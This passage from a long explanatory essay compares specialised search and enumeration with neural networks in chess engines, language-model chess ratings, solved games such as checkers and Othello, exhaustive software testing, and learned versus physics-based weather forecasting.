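The network also relied on ordinary code more than "without search" suggests. That code listed the legal moves and checked for repeated positions, which the network couldn't detect because its input left out the history of the game. In completely winning positions, the network often failed to make progress because it rated many moves about equally. When its top five moves all had forecasts above 99%, the program called Stockfish, whose search the network was meant to replace, and played whichever of the five Stockfish rated highest.

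### The tool as teacher

The network could not have been trained without the engine it imitated. Ruoss and colleagues point out that this kind of training needs a strong source of answers and is unlikely to produce a player much better than that source. They don't know whether more scale would close the gap between the network and the engine.

This doesn't refute absorption, because once training was over the network could play without Stockfish, though less reliably. But it still needed the engine for training, and developers would have to label the positions again to benefit from a stronger Stockfish. Chess is also about as favourable a case for absorption as possible. A clear gap remained between the network and Stockfish even though the engine was superhuman and could label as many positions as the developers could pay for.

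Self-play lets a network learn chess without an outside engine. Leela's networks learned this way, and Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that, without search, these networks play better than their own transformers. A later Leela network plays at grandmaster level using only its move probabilities, according to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026). Leela's networks still learned from search, though, because their training games used it for every move.

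In some positions, a neural network does better than search programs. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) gives the example of a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side can't break. A Leela network with 240 million weights found the only move that holds the draw and correctly scored the position as level. Top alpha-beta engines tend to miss fortresses because they can't search far enough ahead to prove the draw.

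### General models at the board

The networks described so far were all trained specifically for chess, but ordinary language models learned some chess from the game records in their training text. Ruoss and colleagues rated OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct at 1755 against programs when it chose moves by continuing the written record of a game. They left out GPT-4 because others had found that it struggled to finish a game without making an illegal move.

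Progress was uneven after that. *LLM CHESS* (2025) found only one model, OpenAI's o3, that played better than the average chess.com user, rated 611. According to Chessdom, o3 also won the first exhibition tournament for language models on Kaggle, Google's data-science platform, in August 2025.

Kaggle's Game Arena now runs such games continuously. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules for chess. At each turn the model receives the position and all the moves so far as text, and must write one legal move without tools or a list of legal moves. If the move is illegal, the software replies only that it is invalid, and a model that fails four times in one turn loses the game. The ratings therefore measure both how well a model plays and how reliably it follows the rules.

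Separate figures for illegal moves are harder to find. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) counted a narrower failure, answers that weren't valid chess notation. Such answers made up 0.07% of those from GPT-5 with moderate reasoning and 14.4% of those from a Claude Opus model.

Plomecka, Yan and colleagues had rated 39 general models on Game Arena by November 2026 (*Schedule, Rank, Profile*, 2026). They set the weakest model's rating to 0, so the figures below show gaps between models and can't be read as human ratings.

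| Model | Chess rating | Tokens per move | Cost per move (US cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1648 | 16,255 | 15.96 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1437 | 6,684 | 30.67 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1399 | 3,436 | 1.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1315 | 9,176 | 10.67 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1315 | 2,231 | 7.30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1134 | 6,128 | 13.75 |
| o3 | 931 | 19,572 | 15.44 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 763 | 3,071 | 13.48 |
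| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 7,244 | 10.34 |

o3, which won the 2025 exhibition, is now rated 717 points below the leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, and its expected score against that model is fewer than two points in a hundred games. Language models have improved hugely at chess in about fifteen months, but their chess strength doesn't simply follow general ability. Claude Fable 5.1 came ninth across Kaggle's ten games but 23rd at chess, and its successor's chess rating was about 550 points higher. A jump that large between neighbouring versions probably reflects a change in training, though the ratings don't show what changed.

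Language models pick up some human chess knowledge from their training text. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* describes the written reasoning of the Gemini 3 models as relying on piece mobility, pawn structure and king safety. Programmers used to write these ideas into evaluation functions by hand.

### Against an engine

Bhaskar and colleagues at Princeton tested two of these models against engines and calibrated the results to Lichess ratings. With high reasoning effort, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 2201 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 2071. The median grandmaster on Lichess is rated 2730. If the gaps between models on Kaggle carry over to this scale, Gemini 4 Carbon would score between 2530 and 2590, close to the median international master, the title below grandmaster.

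This estimate is rough because each Princeton rating is based on only 32 games and the ratings may be too high. The Princeton team rated its own chess model, Queen, at 2697, but *CHSM8* (2026) rated it at 2354 in a separate test of 200 games.

Even on the favourable figure, Carbon rates well below the specialists. The Leela network that Princeton used rates 2987 on the same scale without search, according to the Princeton results cited in Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026). Full-strength Stockfish is stronger still. It had passed 3700 by August 2025, according to Chessdom's *Kaggle AI Chess Exhibition Tournament LIVE*, although engine ratings come from a different pool of players and don't convert directly into Lichess ratings.

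The difference in cost is larger. If a processor core rents for five cents an hour, the 1.5 seconds of computing that gave Stockfish 16 a rating of 2940 cost about 0.002 cents. A move by Gemini 4 Carbon costs more than 7,000 times as much, and an average game of 42 moves costs nearly seven dollars.

The reason is the same one Brooker gave for counting letters. For each move, Carbon generates about 16,000 tokens and runs a very large network for each token, while DeepMind's searchless player runs a far smaller network about 30 times.

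Language model prices are falling, though. Gemini 3.7 Flash plays better than Gemini 3.1 Pro at a ninth of the cost per move. It would have to become several hundred times cheaper to match the engine's cost, and the engine would still play better.

### Putting the specialist inside the language model

In Queen, Bhaskar and colleagues connected a Leela network to a small language model so that Leela's internal numbers feed into the language model's layers as it writes. The language model makes no tool call, but its chess skill still comes largely from the specialised Leela network. It also explains its moves in words, which neither Leela nor Stockfish can do.

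To see what the Leela part contributed, the team removed it at an early stage of training and gave the language model a written description of the board instead. The rating dropped from 1782 to 514, the lowest possible score, which a player gets by losing every game. Novaknown compares the 514 with the finished model's 2697, but those ratings come from different stages of training. The finished Queen is still 290 points weaker than its own Leela network playing alone, and it seems to lose some of the network's judgement by having to put it into words.

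Queen also played better when its training explanations came from handwritten chess knowledge than when a leading general model wrote them. The team first taught it to explain moves using examples written by GPT-5.6 Sol. They then tried a version that learned from template explanations based on Stockfish's old handcrafted evaluation, which engine developers had since replaced. After this first stage of training, the second version rated 2115, compared with 1782 for the one taught by Sol, and it was still ahead three rounds later.

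The type of network doesn't hold general models back in chess. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) estimates a rating of 2630 for a chess-trained model from the Llama family, which has an ordinary language-model design. The strong chess models were all trained on an enormous number of chess positions, usually with answers supplied by a search program.

Networks have therefore completely taken over evaluation in chess engines, but they are small and built only for chess, and Stockfish's network runs inside its search program. Larger chess-only transformers can replace much of what search contributes, with some loss of strength. Even DeepMind's searchless player still relies on ordinary code for the rules. General models now play respectable chess on their own, but they haven't taken over any part of the engine's job, because Stockfish can supply a better move for a tiny fraction of a cent.

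## Solved games and exhaustive enumeration: when judgement is unnecessary

When only a few pieces are left on the board, a chess engine no longer has to estimate how good a position is. Programmers have computed the result of every such position and stored it in an endgame tablebase, which the engine consults as it plays. Computing the outcome of every possible case in this way is called exhaustive enumeration. If the enumeration was done correctly, a better-trained network can at best match its results.

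### Working backwards from checkmate

One of the simplest tablebases covers king and queen against king. Rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the result, so the program only has to consider ten squares for the lone king. That leaves at most 60 squares for the other king and 62 for the queen, or 37,200 arrangements, each with either side to move. If White has the queen, the program works like this:

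1. It marks every position in which Black is in checkmate.
2. Among positions with White to move, it marks each one from which some move reaches a marked position.
3. Among positions with Black to move, it marks each one where Black has a legal move but every legal move leads to a marked position.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, getting one move further from checkmate each time, until it finds nothing new to mark.
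5. The positions still unmarked are draws.

Suppose White can move the king so that Black has only two legal replies, and the queen can give mate after either one. Step 2 marks the positions after Black's replies, and step 3 marks the position before them. When the program returns to step 2, it marks the position before White's king move as a mate in two.

Captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, so the program needs the smaller tables first. It also needs a table for every piece a pawn could become at the far end of the board.

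During a game, the engine looks up the position after each of its legal moves and plays one with the best result. It doesn't consider king safety or piece mobility. The terms "better" and "worse" lose their meaning because every position is won, drawn or lost, according to ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022). The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) reports that Deep Blue already used tables of five-piece and some six-piece endings.

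revoof, in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, announced the first free tables for seven pieces in 2018. They cover about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ positions in 18.4 terabytes. In February 2026, the chess site Lichess announced a partial table for eight pieces in *Op1*. It takes up 63 tebibytes (about 69 terabytes), and its makers sent it across the Atlantic on three hard drives.

This table is partial because there are about 3.8 × 10¹⁶ legal positions with eight pieces, roughly 90 times as many as with seven. It includes only positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file. Neither pawn can reach the far end without a capture, which leads to a seven-piece position with a known result. Marc Bourzutschky, who generated the table, could therefore leave out most other eight-piece endings. The positions he covered make up 1.3% of the total but about half of the eight-piece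 endings that players reach. Lichess describes full eight-piece tables as "not on the horizon".

Tablebases add little to Stockfish's results. In a test posted in *Tablebase suggestion* (2026), a thread on a computer-chess forum, Stockfish without six-piece tables scored 49.82% over 50,000 fast games against a copy that had them. Its search and learned evaluation are probably good enough for most endings that come up. The tables matter much more for finding the correct result of a single position. Analysts took about thirty years to establish that Black had only one drawing move in a position from the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov. A single lookup in the eight-piece table now confirms this.

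A network might in principle hold the seven-piece chess endgame tables in its weights. But a trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, about a ninth of the tables' compressed size, so a network of that size would have to find regularities that the compression missed. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes hand-built networks for small games, checked against the full solution at every position. For two chess endgames, this method failed to compress the solution into a circuit that a person could derive.

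### Checkers and Othello

A game is strongly solved when the result and the best play are known for every reachable position. A weak solution requires only the result of perfect play from the starting position and a strategy that guarantees it. In *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware*, Böck (2025) produced a lookup table that strongly solves Connect Four, which took 47 hours on one processor core.

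Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions. In *Checkers Is Solved* (2007), Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues proved that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. They had begun work in 1989, used more than 200 processors at once at the peak in 1992, and averaged about 50 computers in the final year.

The proof that solved checkers combines backward analysis with forward search. Backward analysis gave exact results for all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer, which were compressed into a 237-gigabyte database. The forward search then followed each line of play from the start until it reached this database. Players must capture whenever they can, so pieces disappear quickly and the lines reach the database fairly soon. The stored part of the proof contains about 10⁷ positions, each of which needed a search of roughly another 10⁷, or about 10¹⁴ steps in total.

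Neither an endgame database nor forward search would have been enough to solve checkers alone. A database of the whole game would have needed 5 × 10²⁰ entries, and forward search without a database would have visited about 10²¹ positions even on very optimistic assumptions. Schaeffer and his team present their result as evidence for search that uses little knowledge of the game, which is close to Sutton's view. Faster computers did help. The eight-piece part of the database took seven years to compute the first time and a month in 2001. But the team's ingenuity in combining the two methods reduced the work by a factor of millions.

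Othello is much larger, with an estimated 10²⁸ positions. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) proved that it too is a draw. Takizawa listed the 2,958,551 distinct positions with a legal move that can arise after ten moves, and estimated the result of each with Edax, an existing Othello program. Takizawa then picked 2,587 of these that would settle the game if their estimates were correct. Proving those estimates meant solving about 1.5 billion later positions, each with 36 empty squares. Edax searched 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions to do this. At Takizawa's reported search speed, a single 3 GHz core would have needed about 1,300 years.

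| Game | Positions | Computation | What is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 4.5 × 10¹² | 47 hours on one core | Result of every position |
| Chess with seven pieces | 4.2 × 10¹⁴ | Backward analysis, stored in 18.4 terabytes | Result of every position |
| Checkers | 5 × 10²⁰ | 3.9 × 10¹³ positions backward, about 10¹⁴ steps forward | A draw, with a strategy that never loses |
| Othello | About 10²⁸ | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions searched forward | A draw, with a strategy that never loses |
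| Chess from the start | 10⁴⁰ to 10⁵⁰ | Out of reach | Result unknown |

A program with a weak solution can miss a win when its opponent blunders and settle for a draw, because the proof guarantees only a draw. In *Semi-Strongly Solved* (2024), Takizawa proposes an intermediate standard, under which the program must know the best reply in every position it can reach by playing perfectly, whatever the opponent does. For Othello on a 6 × 6 board, this meant examining 43 billion positions, compared with 1.3 billion for a weak solution. An attempt to list every reachable position passed 4.47 trillion before storage ran out, with 25 of the 36 squares filled.

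Very long computations can also go wrong without anyone noticing. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026), a study of small Go boards, puts the chance of a silent processor error in a 20-hour run at about two in a million if the hardware meets its design target. It gives a figure of around one in a thousand for defective cores. It also reports that nobody can reproduce the published results for empty Go boards from public material. Takizawa used error-correcting memory and released the programs and results, so others can recompute any part they doubt.

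### What enumeration requires and what it costs

Enumeration makes judgement unnecessary under five conditions:

- There are finitely many cases.
- The rules determine exactly what follows from each choice.
- A program can compute whether an outcome meets the goal, as it can recognise checkmate.
- No hidden information affects which choice is best.
- Somebody can afford the computation.

A traffic simulator fails the second condition if its rules only approximate how people drive. Running it on every case would show everything the simulator can do, but the results might still differ from real traffic.

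Chance does not rule out exhaustive enumeration if the probabilities are known. In the puzzle 2048, numbered tiles appear at random, but a program can average over the possible tiles. *Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* (2025) gives a full solution for a 12-square board.

Hidden information is a more serious problem. In poker, a bet's value depends on how the opponent would respond with each hand they might hold, and that depends on what they believe about the bettor's cards, so a program can't store a fixed value for each deal in a table. Programs for such games instead search for a strategy close to equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Hidden facts don't matter if the same choice is best whatever they are, and a program can sometimes check this by enumerating them too.

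The cost is easy to estimate:

time = number of cases × cost per case ÷ speed

At a billion cases a second, 10¹⁴ cases take 28 hours and 10²⁰ take about 3,200 years. *Collapsi is strongly solved* (2025) reports solving all 15,765,750 possible deals of a small two-player game in 92 minutes on 20 cores, which works out to an average of about 7 milliseconds of core time per deal.

Faster computers help a great deal with problems of intermediate size. If computing speeds up a hundredfold every decade, as Sutton expects, a job that takes 3,200 years today will take about four months twenty years from now. Chess has at least 10⁴⁰ positions, and the same growth would have to continue for nearly 120 years before a computer could go through them all once in a year. Storage may run out long before then, as it did for Takizawa.

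### Testing software on every input

A 32-bit number has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values. If a function takes one such number and depends on nothing else, a tester can run it on all of them. At a billion tests a second, this takes about four seconds. A function with two such inputs has 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations, and testing them all at the same speed would take about 580 years.

Dawson (2014), in *There's Only Four Billion Floats*, urged programmers to test every input whenever they can. Floats are numbers in the standard format for fractions and very large or small values. Dawson had seen a blog post promoting fast new rounding functions, one of which gave the wrong answer for many numbers, including 1. A general model could read the code of such a function and judge whether it seems right, but it would do better to write a short program that tries every input, because that settles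 the question, provided there is a trusted answer to compare with.

In *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Julia*, Mikaitis, Giordano and Rizyal (2025) tested 24 functions in Julia, a programming language for numerical work. They ran each function on every 32-bit input in its range and compared the answers with a more precise calculation. They measured errors in gaps between neighbouring numbers that the format can store, so an error of less than half a gap means that the function returned the nearest possible number. Only the square root and cube root functions did so for every input. Two others, sinh and cosh, were wrong by up to 2.4 gaps. Because they tested every input, these are the true maximum errors.

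For 64-bit numbers, even a function of one input has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ cases. Mikaitis and his co-authors tested each function for about an hour on 168 cores and checked between 29 and 373 billion inputs, so the largest errors they found are only lower bounds. The cube root function, which had been correct for every 32-bit input, was off by two thirds of a gap for at least one 64-bit input.

The number of tests needed to cover every input depends on the total number of input bits, and each extra bit doubles it. A function of two 16-bit numbers needs as many tests as a function of one 32-bit number. The total includes everything that can affect the result, such as a clock, a file or a setting elsewhere in the program. Many programs that look simple therefore have too many possible inputs to test exhaustively. Solvers can sometimes rule out whole groups of inputs at once, without running the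 program on each of them.

### Leaving cases out

Alpha-beta pruning skips only cases that can't affect the answer, so a bad guess about what to search first slows the search but doesn't change the result. The checkers team relied on this. They began by treating every position that their playing program, Chinook, scored above a certain threshold as a win. Once they had a proof on that assumption, they raised the threshold and filled in the missing parts, repeating this until the proof no longer depended on Chinook's scores. Takizawa likewise used Edax's estimates to choose which positions to solve, and added more when an estimate proved wrong.

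Skipping cases because they look unimportant is much riskier. Many of the calculations for Othello went into positions where one side already seemed clearly ahead. Takizawa points out that nobody could claim even a "pseudo-solution" without proving these, however large the apparent lead. Similarly, chess players nearly always turn a pawn into a queen when it reaches the far end, but occasionally another piece is the only one that works. For the ending of king, rook and three pawns against king, rook and pawn, considering only queens would reduce the number of eight-piece tables needed from 175 to 8, according to Lichess. Some results would then be wrong, and users couldn't tell which.

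Random sampling can't give certainty, but it keeps the number of cases to check manageable. If a tester picks n cases independently, the typical error of the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving the error takes four times as many cases. An estimate of a proportion near one half is typically off by about half a percentage point with 10,000 cases, and by about a twentieth of a point with a million. The total number of cases makes almost no difference to the error, so sampling is useful even when there are 10²⁰ of them.

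The forum test of Stockfish is a sample of this kind. The copy without tablebases scored 0.18 percentage points below even, but the margin of error was about 0.21 points. Another 150,000 games like these would roughly halve the margin, but they wouldn't show how much tablebases help in slower games or from other openings, because every game used the same fast time limit and one collection of unbalanced openings. A sample describes the mix of cases it came from, and someone has to decide how likely each case should be.

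Sampling is also a poor way to find rare failures. If a function fails on exactly one 32-bit input, a million random tests have about a 0.02% chance of finding it.

Checking can't finish when there are infinitely many cases. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which is closely connected with prime numbers. It states that all of them, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line in the complex plane. Platt and Trudgian (2020), in *The Riemann hypothesis is true up to 3 · 10^12*, confirmed this for the lowest 12,363,153,437,138 zeros. Their program counted the zeros on the line and checked that there were no others up to that height. The calculation took 7.5 million core-hours. An earlier one was 725 times as fast, but it sampled the function less finely and used ordinary arithmetic without strict bounds on rounding errors.

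Among other uses, the check gave a proven limit on the error of a standard formula for counting primes, for numbers up to about 2 × 10²⁵. But it proved nothing about the zeros higher up, which were settled only by the general proof in November 2026. Even trillions of successes can mislead. The same formula overestimates the number of primes up to x for every x from 2 to 10¹⁹, yet the mathematician J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it switches between overestimating and underestimating infinitely often.

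Mathematicians can sometimes reduce an infinite problem to a finite one. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to give neighbouring countries different colours on any flat map. There are infinitely many maps, but Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken showed in 1976 that any counterexample would have to contain one of a finite list of arrangements, and they used a computer to help rule out each one. The enumeration was valid only because they had first proved that the list was complete.

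### Choosing the question, the model and the goal

Even when all five conditions hold, somebody has to decide what to enumerate. A general model might take over this work, and a faster enumeration program doesn't make it easier.

The checkers proof establishes the result from the normal starting position, which tournament players rarely play from. They consider it boring, so organisers choose the first three moves at random. There are roughly 300 such openings, and the proof needed only 19. One was a loss for Black, and for several others the team showed only that Black can't win, which was enough to settle the starting position.

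Modelling a game also involves choices. Go has several versions of the rule against endless repetition, and the result on a small board can depend on which one applies. Under the version in *Solving Go under Positional Superko*, players may not recreate any earlier board position, so the legal moves depend on earlier positions as well as the current one. Chess tablebases leave out castling, a special move of the king and rook, which affects less than 0.2% of eight-piece positions.

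Which of two winning moves is better can depend on the goal. Some chess endgame tables count the moves to checkmate. Lichess's eight-piece table counts the moves to checkmate or to a capture or pawn promotion that keeps the win. In one position, White's best move by the second measure is to take a rook immediately, which leads to mate on the third move, but White can mate on the second move by ignoring the rook. A third kind of table accounts for the rule that a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or pawn move. Some positions that are wins in the other tables are draws under this rule. In Othello, a move that wins may not be the one that wins by the most discs.

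Experts can disagree about what counts as correct even in numerical software. James Bach, a software tester, recalls on Satisfice that he teased Apple's numerics testers about having an easy job because every outcome was predictable. Their leader answered that experts disagree about how to interpret the standard for computer arithmetic. Apple's team even had to reproduce some bugs from HP's calculators because scientists had grown used to them. A complete test against the mathematically correct answers would have reported the reproduced bugs as failures.

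Tablebase values are also based on perfect play by both sides. If every legal move leads to a draw, the table gives a player no basis for choosing between them. But most human opponents may go wrong after one of those moves, and a player who wants to win has to judge which one.

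## Weather forecasting: learned models against physical simulation

A weather simulator, like a chess program, calculates what follows from a starting state. But its rules only approximate the atmosphere, so even running it on every possible case would not remove the need for judgement. It is deterministic but often wrong, and in the last few years neural networks have begun to make better forecasts on most measures.

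### How a physical forecast works

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which works for 35 nations, runs the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), which many regard as the leading physical model.

A forecast begins with an estimate of the present weather. Satellites, weather stations, ships and aircraft observe only parts of the atmosphere, and some of their measurements are faulty. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes how the centre fills the gaps using data assimilation, which combines the latest observations with a short forecast from the previous run. The result, called the analysis, gives values such as temperature, wind and humidity at every point on a global grid.

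The simulator then applies equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. It uses the current state of each grid cell and its neighbours to compute that cell's state a few minutes later, and repeats this until it reaches, say, day ten.

Running the same program twice from the same analysis gives the same forecast, but that forecast is only approximate. ECMWF's grid cells are about 9 kilometres across, larger than many clouds, so the program uses simplified formulas to approximate convection, turbulence and other small-scale processes. The analysis also contains errors, which grow because the atmosphere is chaotic. According to *AIFS-SUBS* (Snell, 2026), most of the information in the starting state is lost after about two weeks. ECMWF therefore also runs an ensemble of about 50 forecasts with slightly different starting states. If 15 of the 50 show rain, the estimated chance of rain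 is 30%.

### How a network learns to forecast

Most learned forecasters replace only the second stage, the stepping forward in time. They learn from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of decades of past weather, without being given the equations of physics. During training, the network typically receives the state of the atmosphere at two times six hours apart and predicts the state six hours later. The training procedure compares this prediction with ERA5 and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. To make a real forecast, the software gives the network the latest analysis and feeds each prediction back in as input, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps.

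GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, was one of the first neural networks to forecast weather more accurately than the physical model. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared GraphCast and two other networks, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with ECMWF's high-resolution physical forecast for 2020. GraphCast and FuXi had smaller average errors than the physical forecast for temperature at most forecast lengths, and all three networks did better for wind speed at nearly all of them.

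GraphCast is trained to minimise squared error, which pushes its forecasts towards the average of the possible outcomes. If a storm might pass either north or south of a city, the average is a weak, smeared storm that matches neither outcome. GenCast, which DeepMind introduced in December 2024, avoids this by producing an ensemble of forecasts. It refines random noise step by step into one plausible next state of the atmosphere, and different noise gives a different forecast.

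*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares GenCast and its successor, WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's physical ensemble on temperatures over land in 2022. The main score compares the whole spread of forecast temperatures with the temperature that occurred. Three days ahead, GenCast beat the physical ensemble by 17% on this score, and WeatherNext 2 beat it by 25%.

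### Learned forecasts in daily use

ECMWF put its own learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), into regular service in February 2025 and added an ensemble version that July. Both run alongside the physical system. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that AIFS typically reduces errors by 5–15% in forecasts several days ahead. Its rain forecasts are about 10% better, which amounts to half a day to a day of extra warning.

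The AIFS ensemble also runs more than ten times as fast as the physical one and uses about a thousandth of the energy, according to ECMWF. A network can jump six hours at a time, while the simulator has to work through the minutes in between. These gains don't extend to the analysis, which both systems need. Here the learned system is both more accurate and more efficient, whereas in chess the specialised search program was better and far more efficient than a general model. ECMWF is now piloting a package that runs AI forecasts on desktop-like machines, described in *Forecast-in-a-Box* (Remete, 2026).

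ECMWF launched a second version of AIFS in May 2026 and stopped running GraphCast and other outside models at the same time. In December it announced that it was also running another, experimental version for forecasts up to six weeks ahead. Snell reports that this model matches the physical ensemble from week two to week six, with much smaller systematic errors.

Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026), in *WeatherNext 3*, compared Google's latest system with the second AIFS ensemble over six weeks in July and August 2026. For conditions above the surface, WeatherNext 3 was about 10% better on average during the first week of a forecast. It also improved on WeatherNext 2 by roughly 5%, equivalent to six more hours of forecast at the same quality. Forecasting has traditionally gained about a day per decade, so a six-hour gain used to take two and a half years, but WeatherNext 3 came little more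 than a year after WeatherNext 2.

### Record extremes and local detail

A yearly average can hide large errors on the few days that matter most. Zhang and colleagues therefore picked out every case in 2020 in which the temperature or wind at a grid point broke the record for that month since 1979. There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, many of them at neighbouring points in the same event. On these cases the physical model beat all the networks at almost every forecast length. The networks predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their errors were larger when the weather broke the record by more. Sebastian Engelke, one of the team, concluded in a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology press release (KIT, 2026) that physical models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

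Two papers from October 2026 challenge this conclusion. Wessel and colleagues object that GraphCast and the other networks in the test forecast an average, while the physical model's single run shows one possible outcome. Suppose there is a 10% chance of 40°C and a 90% chance of 30°C. A network that forecasts the average will forecast 31°C. If the test includes only the days that reached 40°C, that forecast will look terrible, and a model that always forecasts 40°C will look perfect.

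Wessel and colleagues instead compared learned ensembles with a physical ensemble. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physical ensemble, compared with 11–21% for GenCast and 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. Both learned ensembles also gave better probabilities for records at every forecast length, so they weren't simply forecasting heat more often.

The lead author of the original study also co-wrote the other paper, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which scored the same kinds of single forecast in several ways. The physical model tended to score better when only records that actually occurred counted, while the networks generally scored better when false alarms were also penalised. Most of the networks' errors on records were misses, and most of the physical model's were false alarms. The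 difference came mainly from how often each model forecast a record, which a statistical correction can change, and less from how well it distinguished likely records from unlikely ones.

Zhang and colleagues partly addressed this objection by also testing the cases in which a model forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. The physical model still did better. But the ensemble comparison is closer to how weather services work and is the better guide for heat, although it covers only one year and one variable, and ECMWF has since improved its physical ensemble. Even the learned ensembles missed about half of the heat records at individual weather stations, while the physical ensemble missed 62–63%.

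The case for physical models is stronger for violent winds. Haiden and Chevallier report that AIFS predicts the positions of tropical cyclones better than IFS but makes the storms too weak. ECMWF reports that, two days ahead of Storm Éowyn in January 2025, AIFS placed the strongest wind more accurately but put its speed at 33 metres per second, compared with the physics-based figure of 46. The speed may matter more than the location to someone deciding whether to close a bridge.

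Physical models have also offered finer detail. The first AIFS ensemble had a resolution of 31 kilometres, compared with 9 kilometres for the physical ensemble. WeatherNext 3 has largely closed this gap for conditions near the surface, with hourly forecasts on a grid of about 11 kilometres. At weather stations not used in its training, its short-range temperature forecasts scored up to 40% better than the physical ensemble's. How well heavy rain can be forecast is still an open question, because Rasp and colleagues tested amounts only up to 4 millimetres in six hours, as heavier falls were too rare to score reliably.

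### Combining physics and learning

NeuralGCM, a 2024 model from Google, keeps part of the simulator. According to *Track-Dependent Links between Tropical Cyclones and Extratropical Predictability* (2026), a conventional program solves the equations for large-scale air movements, and components trained on ERA5 replace the formulas for processes too small for the grid. This division is sensible because physicists know the large-scale equations well and the small-scale formulas are the weakest part of the simulator. It also fits Rezende's remark that the bitter lesson applies more strongly where knowledge of the domain is weak.

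However, the version of NeuralGCM in that study was limited to a 1.4-degree grid, roughly 150 kilometres at the equator, and its learned components don't explicitly represent the convection that drives tropical cyclones. It also doesn't forecast temperature near the ground, so Wessel and colleagues had to leave it out of their main comparison.

Wessel and colleagues also tested a much simpler hybrid, which uses past errors to correct physical forecasts, as weather services routinely do. They fitted a basic correction to each grid point, using forecasts from 2018 and 2019. It improved the physical ensemble's overall score by 14%, more than half of WeatherNext 2's gain, and the corrected ensemble missed about as few heat records as the networks did. But it forecast about 1.4 records for each one that occurred, and its probabilities for extremes were clearly worse than the networks'.

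ECMWF also adds some physical knowledge to AIFS by hand, such as a rule that rainfall can't be negative. Its *Newsletter No. 187* (2026) describes the centre's aim as "not to replace physically based modelling" but to combine the strengths of both approaches.

### What the networks still take from physics

ECMWF made the ERA5 reanalysis by data assimilation, which combines observations with short forecasts from a physical model. Where there were few observations, the values depend heavily on those forecasts. *FuXiWeather2* (2026) calls networks that learn from such data "reanalysis emulators".

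DeepMind's chess network also learned from the program it was meant to replace, and it remained weaker than that program. Learned forecasters could do better because they learn how one analysis leads to the next, with each analysis corrected by new observations, instead of copying the simulator's ten-day forecasts. Their training data therefore contain information about the real atmosphere that the simulator's equations lack. However, the network also learns any errors that remain in the analyses, which Rasp and colleagues note have known biases in rainfall and surface temperature.

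An improvement to the physical system, IFS, can make the learned system, AIFS, less accurate. In a 2026 upgrade to IFS, ECMWF changed the treatment of the ocean and sea ice, which altered the analyses. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, reports that when the first version of AIFS started from the new analyses, its errors in temperature near the ground rose by up to 20%. The errors rose because the new analyses differed from the data AIFS was trained on.

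ECMWF retrained AIFS with five months of trial data from the new system, which removed most of the problem. In *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026) still found larger errors in the Arctic when they compared forecasts with the new analyses. When compared with observations there, AIFS generally remained better than IFS. ECMWF expects that future upgrades to the physical model will very probably require a new AIFS.

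Forecasting directly from observations would end this dependence. It could also use more of the data, since ERA5 uses less than 5% of the available observations, according to ECMWF. ECMWF's experimental system, AI-DOP, uses no analyses in training or in operation. Boucher, Alexe and colleagues tested it on June 2022 in *AI-DOP*. At the start of a forecast, its error for temperature near the ground was 1.8 degrees, compared with 2.4 for IFS at the same resolution, and it remained more accurate until day four. Higher in the atmosphere, outside the tropics, the two were about equally accurate for the first 24 to 36 hours, then IFS was better. By November 2026, ECMWF had a prototype running in real time that could produce forecasts within minutes of receiving new observations.

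ObsCast, a Microsoft system for regional forecasting, uses two neural networks. The first fills in the weather between stations using satellite and radar data, and the second is trained to forecast the maps that the first produces. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (Zhao, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared ObsCast with leading physical models over the United States for up to 18 hours ahead. ObsCast had smaller errors for most measures near the surface, though the main American short-range model predicted temperature slightly better after 14 hours. ObsCast also had trouble near the Canadian border at longer range, because it lacks a continuous forecast of the weather entering from outside its region.

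| System | What it learned from | What each forecast starts from | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
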